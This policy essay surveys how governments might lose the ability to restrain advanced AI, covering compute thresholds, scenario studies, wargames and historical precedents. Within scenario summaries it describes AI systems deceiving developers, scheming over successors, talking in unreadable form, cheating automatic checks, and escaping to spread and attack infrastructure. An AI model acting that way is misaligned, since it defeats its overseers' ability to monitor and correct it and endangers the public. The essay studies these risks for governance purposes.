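By the time a government recognises the danger of AI, it might no longer be able to restrain it. Barnett (2026) asks how this could happen in *The Closing Window*. He works at MIRI, whose four geopolitical scenarios include its proposed off-switch. His question also matters to people who think a halt would be unnecessary today.

He starts from the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which relies on governments being able to track and monitor AI chips. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help substantially in building a model that could, or do either after modification.

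Governments have to act before such a model exists because it is much easier to control how a model is trained than how it is used. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a handful. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company deleted every copy, it could not prove to a rival country that it had.

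Barnett identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Methods of defeating chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | |
| Weaker training thresholds | | Training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research | Continued progress in algorithms; new approaches to AI, including models that gain ability by running for longer |
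| Dangerous models | | | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can survive and spread without human help |
| Politics | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of deterrence and enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China | |

All five pathways that he rates almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and cannot reliably take back. Governments cannot make researchers forget an algorithm, though they can find chips or change their minds about inspections.

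The pathways also affect each other. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model, which could then be released or begin to spread by itself. Dependence on AI makes the immediate losses from restraint more visible to voters, although a regime that let people keep using existing systems would reduce those losses.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, Barnett considers the influence of AI companies reversible. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Companies can use their influence to gain more wealth, and then use that wealth to gain more influence.

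### How long a training-compute threshold lasts

Progress in algorithms is the easiest pathway to quantify. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, training the same model will take 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. After three years, it will take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations if *g* is 3 (10²⁶ ÷ 27), or about 5 × 10²⁰ if *g* is 60 (10²⁶ ÷ 216,000).

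The table shows when the dangerous model would fall below each of the two limits in the treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Falls below the ban at 10²⁴ | Falls below monitoring at 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | After 4.2 years | After 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ | After 2 years | After 4 years |
| 60 times | 5 × 10²⁰ | After 1.1 years | After 2.2 years |

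The threshold of 10²⁵ in Sanders and Casar's bill would last about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date, possibly before the first court case about it ends. Governments can lower it, but they would then have to supervise more and more small developers. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable because the rules might eventually apply to individual citizens. The alternative is to slow the improvement itself. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

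The range is so wide partly because "efficiency" can mean different things. Researchers may measure how well a model predicts text or how well it solves problems, and they may or may not count better training data as a better algorithm. The highest estimate concerns catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers find ways to match a leading model with less computing power. For instance, they can train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is much easier than reaching a new level for the first time. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders must infer the rate from incomplete data.

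During a halt, the slower rates may be the better guide if nobody has yet built the dangerous model, because nobody can copy it. Once it exists, even inside one company, the catch-up rate becomes more relevant and the threshold may fail much sooner. Neither rate is certain to continue for three years. A gain of 216,000 times would require small models to do things that may need a large one, and a halt would also end many of the large experiments that researchers learn from.

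### Whether a late response must fail

Different measures fail at different times, so there is no single "point of no return." A government that is too late to recall one model may still be able to prevent the next, more dangerous one. It might also limit how many copies of a released model can run, since running millions of them takes a great many chips.

Barnett emphasises that nobody knows where these points are. Researchers cannot say how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise such a point only after passing it. For the same reason, the researchers who set conditions for warning shots required them to be timely. But the same uncertainty could lead officials to give up while restraint is still possible.

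The best reason to think a late response could work is that few companies can make advanced AI chips. A small number of factories produce nearly all of them, using memory chips and lithography machines from a handful of suppliers. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a country that lost access to advanced chips could not quickly replace them. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. Even a government that had ignored AI for years could start with the chip factories and the largest data centres, if the few other key countries cooperated.

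Controlling new chips would do little about the chips people already owned, but it would become more useful as those wore out or became too slow to compete. Barnett considers existing chips harder to track than new production, and their number is growing quickly in smaller countries. The number of chips that governments miss also matters more than the percentage. If they could find 95% of all AI chips, the remaining 5% might still be enough to train a dangerous model, especially after several years of better algorithms.

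Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical. They argue that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to produce, while AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and openly available models are only months behind the best private ones, so they expect restrictions to cause a delay of a few months at most. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and both sides could be right about them. The need for chips is a real obstacle to training the next frontier model but a much smaller one to using a model that people have already downloaded. The estimate of a few months also depends on leading developers continuing to advance and others continuing to copy them.

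Some preparations would be modest compared with a halt. Barnett wants governments to track AI chips, keep their production concentrated, fund better monitoring technology, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and start talks between the United States and China. Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency and outside audits, though they would use the information to strengthen defences rather than to prepare for a halt. In May 2026 they were still waiting for the US federal government to take concrete action on transparency or audits.

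## Written scenarios and simulation games

Researchers can examine a pathway by writing it as a story or asking people to act it out. Scenarios help people prepare for futures that are plausible but not likely. Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s at RAND, an American research organisation. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) write in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that businesses adopted scenario analysis after the oil company Shell used it to get through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors.

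Writing a scenario forces the author to decide who does what, when and why. Readers can then spot inconsistencies, such as a minister banning a model in March because of test results that arrive in June. They can also see which people could have changed the ending and what those people knew when they made their decisions.

However, a scenario cannot show how likely its sequence of events is. Each added detail makes the scenario less likely, as each added step does for a pathway, even though detail makes a story easier to believe.

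### Five sets of scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They aimed to predict the future as accurately as possible, and they recommend neither of the scenario's two endings. They arrived at the "race" ending by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular outcome. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending, which branches off from the same story, to show a more hopeful alternative.

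In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a recommendation titled *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement by 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five "plausible and stretching" scenarios that policymakers can use to test their assumptions. Because the scenarios are meant to stretch people's thinking, they are not necessarily the five most likely. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher of MIRI, are closer to strategies that governments might follow.

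| Scenarios | Author and method | Trigger | Who decides | Response | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project; a forecast written one period at a time | Signs that a company's best model is deceiving it, then a leak | A committee of company leaders and US officials | Race: continue. Slowdown: shut the model down and build a safer one | One of many possible futures |
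| *AI 2040* | AI Futures Project; a recommended plan, worked out step by step | The approach of superintelligence and pressure on US presidential candidates | The US and Chinese governments | An agreement that delays superintelligence by ten years | "Plausible enough to aim for" |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | UK government; a foresight project | Different developments in AI capabilities by 2030 | The policymakers who use the scenarios | They test their own policies against each scenario | "Plausible and stretching" |
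| *Advanced AI Possible Futures* | CFG; staff drafts with structured feedback from outside experts | Different speeds of progress and degrees of concentration among developers | Varies by scenario | Two endings for each scenario | "Plausible trajectories" |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | MIRI; analysis of four strategies and their risks | Governments realise how much AI matters to their power | Mostly the US and Chinese governments | A halt, a US national project, light-touch regulation or threats of sabotage | Light-touch regulation is likely at first but will not last |

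"Plausible" appears in most of the last column, where it mostly seems to mean "coherent". The CFG set also includes a scenario, Plateau, in which restraint is hardly needed because governments have no superintelligence to stop. Models run short of useful data, AI agents learn to cheat the automatic checks on their work, and AI settles into narrow uses without ever reaching general intelligence.

The MIRI set is the most explicit about how one response might lead to another. Barnett and Scher expect light-touch regulation to end once private companies can build systems that create new weapons of mass destruction, because no government would then leave those companies alone. The US government might start a national project, or worried rivals might threaten sabotage. The close monitoring that such threats require could develop into the off-switch that MIRI wants. A halt could therefore begin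 from any of the other three scenarios, or governments could choose it directly.

Barnett and Scher rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for locking in a bad political order. They rate a national project as high-risk on everything except misuse. But the ratings for a halt assume that it works, and they admit that one would be difficult to achieve. Their diagram of how the scenarios connect omits every failure because it assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at each step, so counting its branches would make the outlook seem much better than they think it is.

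The RAND scenario "The Corked Bottle" comes closest to the accident pathway. As a RAND newsletter summarises it, a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

These sets are not independent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues used wargames to write *AI 2027*, and CFG got informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while refining its own scenarios. If several sets contain a race between the United States and China, this may be partly because their writers talk to each other.

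### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain leads AI development. By autumn 2027, its best system, Agent-4, does most of the company's AI research. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and may be planning to design its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. They want to go back to an older model, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because a Chinese company is only about two months behind.

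Somebody then leaks the researchers' warning to the press. The public is furious, and the US government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while the evidence against it is frightening but inconclusive.

In the race ending, the committee accepts a quick fix and carries on, and humanity eventually dies out. In the slowdown ending, the committee first stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating in a form people cannot read. This lets investigators confirm the deception, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to older models, and builds a new system whose reasoning people can follow. The president gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of the other leading American companies, so the United States keeps its lead despite the slowdown. OpenBrain still builds superintelligence in 2028, so the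 slowdown is brief even in the hopeful ending.

Both endings follow from the same leak and public anger, which suggests that a warning shot may only leave a few people with a decision to make. The slowdown also requires a lot of luck, because the researchers must notice the deception while they can still act, and a committee with authority over the leading company must already exist when the choice has to be made.

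The AI Futures Project has since questioned parts of this ending. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so it gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind. It also departs from the story in which OpenBrain simply discovers the problem and shuts Agent-4 down. A commenter on the piece praises it for exploring assumptions about whether Agent-4 would resist and whether the US government would act competently.

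With rivals that close, a company that stopped for six weeks would probably lose its lead unless the others stopped too. Yet Anthropic had strong competitors when it promised its own delay in November 2026, so the fear of losing a lead does not always stop a company from promising to wait.

People who trust *AI 2027* often point to its track record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting that coding agents would quickly take over in early 2026, as well as "something like the fight over Fable", one of Anthropic's models. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Most of this record also concerns technology, and correct predictions about coding agents don't show that the scenario is right about what a committee will do when it has to choose between safety and a lead over China.

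### The agreement in *AI 2040*

A ten-year delay requires agreement between the US and Chinese governments, whereas a committee could slow a single company. In the AI Futures Project's story, people keep asking both US presidential candidates what they will do about AI, and the candidates propose increasingly dramatic ideas. The US and China reach an agreement by 2029, and governments then negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production.

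Despite the limits, the average person in the story becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, partly because a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains from AI. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". This growth helps explain why voters and leaders in the story might accept the agreement, but it also makes the plan depend on an economic model of conditions nobody has observed.

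Each government must also be able to check that the other is obeying. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors could easily detect forbidden training runs at known companies. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could get read-only access to these records and use AI agents to search them. This is a good argument about companies that cooperate, but such access would not help find a secret laboratory. A Chinese inspector with access to an American company's logs could also learn the research methods the company most wants to protect, and American inspectors could do the same in China.

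Plan A may cope with secret projects better than more drastic plans would. If governments dismantled the whole supply chain for AI chips, a hidden project with 100,000 chips might give its owner a great advantage, but it would matter much less if large, supervised data centres kept running.

The most detailed objection comes from a reader who admired the scenario, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. The reader thinks the scenario implicitly assumes that by 2028 political leaders will see AI the way AI safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that cannot be separated from relations with China. The reader argues that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects and do not reliably prioritize the most important problems, citing American military action in Iran and Venezuela when China was plainly the bigger challenge.

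The reader also asks why the US government would not take over the AI companies. Existing law might allow it, the companies are unpopular, and a candidate who promised a takeover would have a simpler message than one who promised inspections. The United States has also taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol. On this view, leaders would make a deal with China only if they believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to require one, and in that case they would not leave it in private hands.

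This last step is too strong, because a government can control a dangerous industry through licences and inspectors without owning it. But the first objection is serious, because the agreement resembles Futerman's existential-risk route, and the hardest part of that route is persuading leaders of the danger.

Semafor reports that other critics, who want faster AI development, reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) opened an online discussion of the plan, and the first person to reply had "always struggled to understand who these [documents] are supposed to be for".

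The AI Futures Project can answer some of this criticism by pointing out that it was giving advice, and a plan may be worth following even if governments will probably ignore it. But calling the plan plausible enough to aim for is a claim about politics, and the scenario's detail doesn't show that the claim is true.

### Racing and cooperation in Intelligence Rising

In a written scenario, the writer decides what everyone does, whereas in a simulation game the players decide and sometimes surprise the designers. The best-documented game about AI is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-play exercises at Oxford and Cambridge. Players race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

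The game usually has four teams, which play the United States, China, an American technology company and a Chinese one. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. It can keep its choices secret. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others', and a facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice. For example, China might blockade Taiwan's chip exports in the same turn that the American company signs a safety treaty and secretly breaks it.

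Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. In these games, technology companies nearly always raced when research was public. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves until the end. A score for global stability started at 7 out of 10 and could drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked to keep the leader from finishing.

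When a team was ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator almost always gave it the option to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew a great deal about AI risk.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one party with a strong research programme cheated. Agreements that players drafted in a hurry near the end often broke down and led to cyberattacks or war.

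The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Pausing before AGI also often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought this was perhaps less realistic. Even when nobody broke an agreement, a final roll of the dice typically helped decide whether the AI was safe.

Governments in the game mostly reacted to the previous problem. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies automated jobs on a large scale. AI decided US presidential elections in only a small number of games, and only near the end. Governments that acted firmly on safety at the start sometimes shifted their attention elsewhere in later turns. The facilitators suspect that real governments might become complacent in the same way, and might need a warning shot before they return their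 attention to safety.

### Exercises with government officials

RAND has run shorter exercises, each about a single crisis. Girven reports 52 sessions in about a year, using nine crises. In each two-hour session, a facilitator describes a crisis, the players discuss what to do, and then the situation changes.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game, which began in spring 2025. Players acted as senior US officials advising the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

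The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not do both, so a wrong guess in the first days could turn an accident into a conflict between rivals it might have united. Players asked for better ways to trace attacks and for a private channel to Beijing, which governments would have to set up beforehand.

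Players also wanted ways to shut down infected machines, backups for food and finance, and weapons to use against the agents. In every session, some players wanted to speed up the development of AI for cyberdefence. Smith and colleagues' list of the capabilities and plans that players requested does not include stopping frontier AI development. Even after an AI system had escaped human control, the players mainly thought about containing it.

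Another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), dealt with AI and biological weapons. The measures the paper lists for better preparing the US government are again ways to adapt. They include monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, watching for outbreaks and gathering more intelligence.

European governments may also find it hard to act against an AI developer they have supported. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers. Criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, an invented AI model that the ministers' own government had funded and promoted. To act against its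 developer, the ministers had to admit their own mistake and damage a national asset. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on what the developer told them.

In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The ministers lost what influence they had, because no company could now withdraw the model. They spent much of the exercise debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and found international negotiations too slow to help. But they also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting preparations, which fits the idea of a policy window.

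CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted for about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives.

### Who plays and who writes the rules

Some findings from these games reflect their rules. In Intelligence Rising, companies race ahead by design unless governments act first, and the designers observed that governments usually fell behind. The American team also had to pass extra checks, representing opposition in Congress or the courts, before it could nationalise a company, and nationalisation was rarer in the United States than in China. Both rules may be realistic, but these results are not separate evidence that they are. The designers also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, though they later judged this pace surprisingly accurate.

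The same three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote about the results, which gave them a great deal of influence. They relied partly on memory because they had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these biases, and an independent colleague organised their recollections.

The players were also an unusual group, mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. One might expect such players to slow down more readily than real executives, so their failure to do so is more worrying.

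On the other hand, players may race more at the end of a game than real governments would, because players don't have to live with the result. A team that deploys unsafe AI on the final turn risks only losing the game, and if it waits, it never finds out what would have happened.

The facilitators found that players portraying China took safety at least as seriously as those portraying the United States, and did so more consistently. Few of the players were Chinese, so this finding mostly reflects how Westerners imagine China. Even American players found it hard to switch between portraying presidents of different parties.

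RAND recruited people with more relevant experience, but only 17 of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency sessions were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. RAND's scenario and questions may also have shaped the answers. Players who face AI agents that have already spread around the world will naturally discuss how to fight them, and asking what capabilities and plans the government needs will steer the discussion toward those topics. If the scenario had begun three months earlier, with a warning from a safety researcher, players might have shown more interest in a pause.

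Gruetzemacher and colleagues want teams in other parts of the world to build and run their own games. If Chinese officials playing a game by Chinese designers also cheated on agreements, that would be much better evidence than another session in Oxford.

The games also largely leave out the public. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll every second turn represents voters, and the facilitator adjusts it for conditions such as unemployment or unrest. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, the public's reaction came up in only two of the four sessions, and the players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Such games can provide some evidence about how officials and companies behave under pressure, but very little about whether mass unemployment or years of warnings would turn voters against AI.

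## Historical cases of response to dangerous technology

Real crises involve the voters, journalists and lobbyists that simulation games mostly leave out, and their outcomes aren't scripted. Past dangers have led to treaties, domestic reforms, a race between rivals and, in some cases, very little action. Comparing these cases may help explain why the responses differed.

### Two nuclear accidents

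On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realise the reactor was losing cooling water. They cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

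Public opinion still changed quickly. According to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants before the accident and 30% opposed it. Immediately afterward, each side had about 45%. Earlier American accidents had killed people but received much less attention. This one happened days after the release of the film that Klee mentions, in a week with little other news, and the plant's owner repeatedly made reassuring statements that it later had to retract.

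Seven months after the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission concluded that it would have been a minor incident without human failures, as quoted in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document. The NRC then tightened operator training, required plants to report serious events immediately and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. Reactor owners also set up an institute to inspect one another. These changes lasted, and the NRC says they made reactors significantly safer, though it is judging its own work. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* cites internal reports which found that the agency often failed to inspect plants or did not understand what needed to change. The industry's institute may therefore have achieved more.

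The Three Mile Island accident did not lead to a treaty. It harmed no other country, and the United States could fix its own rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, did start sending experts to review nuclear plants when governments invited them. NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes* reports that the accident sped up plans for these reviews, which began in 1982.

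Three Mile Island is also weaker support for Klee's prediction of a long delay than it appears. Reactor construction slowed in the 1980s largely, and perhaps entirely, because of economic trends and regulation that predated the accident.

Seven years later, on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. On 21 May, the IAEA's governing board assigned experts to draft two treaties, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

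The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a country to report any accident whose radiation might affect another country. It took effect a month after it was adopted, and the Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 136 parties. The United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers emergency help and took effect in February 1987.

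The drafters could work this fast because much of the text already existed. In June 1982, a group of experts had recommended closer cooperation. The IAEA published voluntary guidance on emergency assistance in January 1984 and the *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* in 1985. Chernobyl led governments to make similar rules binding.

The treaties also required little of governments beyond warning and helping each other. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, points out that neither treaty concerns the safe operation of reactors or the prevention of accidents. A treaty on reactor safety did not follow until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on penalties. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only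 on a non-binding action plan.

### The ozone hole and COVID-19

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies disputed the theory and lobbied against regulation for about ten years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but no treaty limited the gases.

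In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after scientists first warned that industrial chemicals could destroy ozone. The treaty initially required modest cuts in these chemicals, which members could strengthen as evidence accumulated, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members later created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every country has ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

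After years of preparation, the UN Environment Programme persuaded governments to sign a framework treaty two months before scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The chemical company DuPont expected to profit from replacements for CFCs and stopped opposing limits. Secretary of State George Shultz pushed for a strong treaty, although the Reagan administration generally disliked regulation. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, so the treaty is a better precedent for acting under uncertainty than people often assume.

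COVID-19 did far more visible harm and led to a weaker response. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a report for the London research institute Chatham House, gives an official toll of more than 7 million deaths and estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020. Almost two years later, its members agreed to negotiate a treaty, which they adopted in 2025. The treaty gives the WHO no power to enforce it, the United States has not joined, and governments postponed a decision on how to share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them.

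During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists cooperated very well to share genetic data and develop vaccines quickly, but rich countries then bought most of the early doses. Politicians had strong reasons to protect their own voters first, even though everyone would have gained from controlling the virus. The dispute about the virus's origin made matters worse because it let governments spend their time blaming each other.

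After SARS spread internationally in 2003, governments strengthened the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to further calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. Despite these warnings, countries were not ready for the next outbreak.

### Sputnik and the 2008 financial crisis

A warning can also make governments speed up. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, an American rear admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch," but the public was frightened. Although Americans already knew that the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb and had tested a long-range missile that August, a satellite passing overhead made them realise that Soviet rockets could reach them.

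Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957, the US Congress passed a law to fund science and language teaching. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled from its level before the launch. The United States and the Soviet Union then raced to the moon. Many Americans had feared that the next satellite would carry nuclear warheads. The Outer Space Treaty addressed that fear by banning nuclear weapons in orbit, but it came ten years after Sputnik and did not stop either country from building missiles.

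Americans saw Sputnik as a rival's achievement rather than an accident, so the obvious response was to catch up. An AI breakthrough in China might have a similar effect on Washington.

The 2008 financial crisis is the closest precedent for regulation after an economic shock. American mortgage lending collapsed, and the losses spread through banks around the world that had lent to each other. Governments first rescued the banks, then set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to monitor risks across countries. They also agreed on the Basel III standards, which require banks to hold more capital against losses. The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation, in July 2010. Most major financial centres follow Basel III, and the Board remains important almost twenty years later.

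According to Wilkinson and colleagues, this response came about because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts broadly understood how it had spread, and central banks already had emergency powers. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

These reforms were meant to help banks survive the next crisis, not to stop banking, because the economy needed banks. If AI companies collapsed after governments and businesses had come to depend on them, officials might likewise rescue the companies and then regulate them. That outcome would be very different from the halt that Sterri and Skjelbred predict.

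### Restraint without a disaster

Some restraint began before a technology had harmed anyone. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists headed by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

The following February, after a pause of about seven months, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions that matched the risk. Some experiments would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

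This case is encouraging, but a pause was easy to achieve because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody was yet selling a product. The scientists who asked for the pause would themselves have to stop work, and they knew what conditions would allow them to resume.

In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops, although nobody had shown that those already on sale were harming people. Mad cow disease had recently destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators, and environmental groups and supermarkets turned against the technology. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the United States and other exporters complained to the World Trade Organization. But in 2015 the EU allowed each member country to ban cultivation, and more than half soon did so in all or part of their territory.

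Europe has restricted the growing of genetically modified crops for more than a quarter of a century without a disaster to justify doing so. This has required little sacrifice, because Europe already had plenty of food and its farmers still import large amounts of modified soya as animal feed. A country that banned the training of frontier models could similarly keep using foreign ones, which would make the ban easier to maintain but do little to slow AI elsewhere.

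### Pauses that end and pauses that last

Past moratoria have varied greatly in length, which matters to people who support an AI pause. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) divides them into those that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become indefinite bans. The first group includes the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the US government's 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The second includes bans on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and the editing of genes that people pass on to their children.

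He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that kept advanced AI from spreading for at least ten years longer than it otherwise would, with no fixed end date. He describes three ways this might happen:

- Governments might ban AI development openly, as many have banned human cloning.
- They might extend a temporary pause. After Fukushima, Germany suspended some nuclear power for what was supposed to be three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.
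- They might regulate AI so strictly that developing it remained legal but almost impossible. Barnett compares this to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

Barnett thinks a temporary pause on AI would tend to continue by default. If companies had to prove that a new system was safe, they might fail for decades, since a dangerous system could hide its intentions. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it might cause a sudden jump in capabilities. The longer the pause lasted, the larger that jump would be and the more nervous governments would become about allowing it. People who feared for their jobs might also want to keep the pause, even if the safety researchers who first asked for it were satisfied.

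Barnett considers an indefinite pause harmful, partly because enforcing it would get harder every year. If an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, and the price of computation halved every two to three years, falling prices would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. Ordinary people could eventually afford to train dangerous systems. He suspects that only a global police state could maintain the pause for more than a few decades.

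Critics replied to the essay that governments would abandon a pause long before they accepted that much surveillance. If so, Barnett's argument is more a reason to expect a long pause to fail than to fear that it would succeed. Another critic argued that a moratorium could allow particular systems as experts found them safe. Barnett answered that people who call for a pause usually mean that nobody may build the technology until the pause ends.

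His examples also don't fit neatly into his two groups. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. The 1963 treaty came after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and it still allowed underground tests. Germany had decided to phase out nuclear power about a decade before Fukushima and had only recently postponed the closures, so it returned to an existing plan after the accident.

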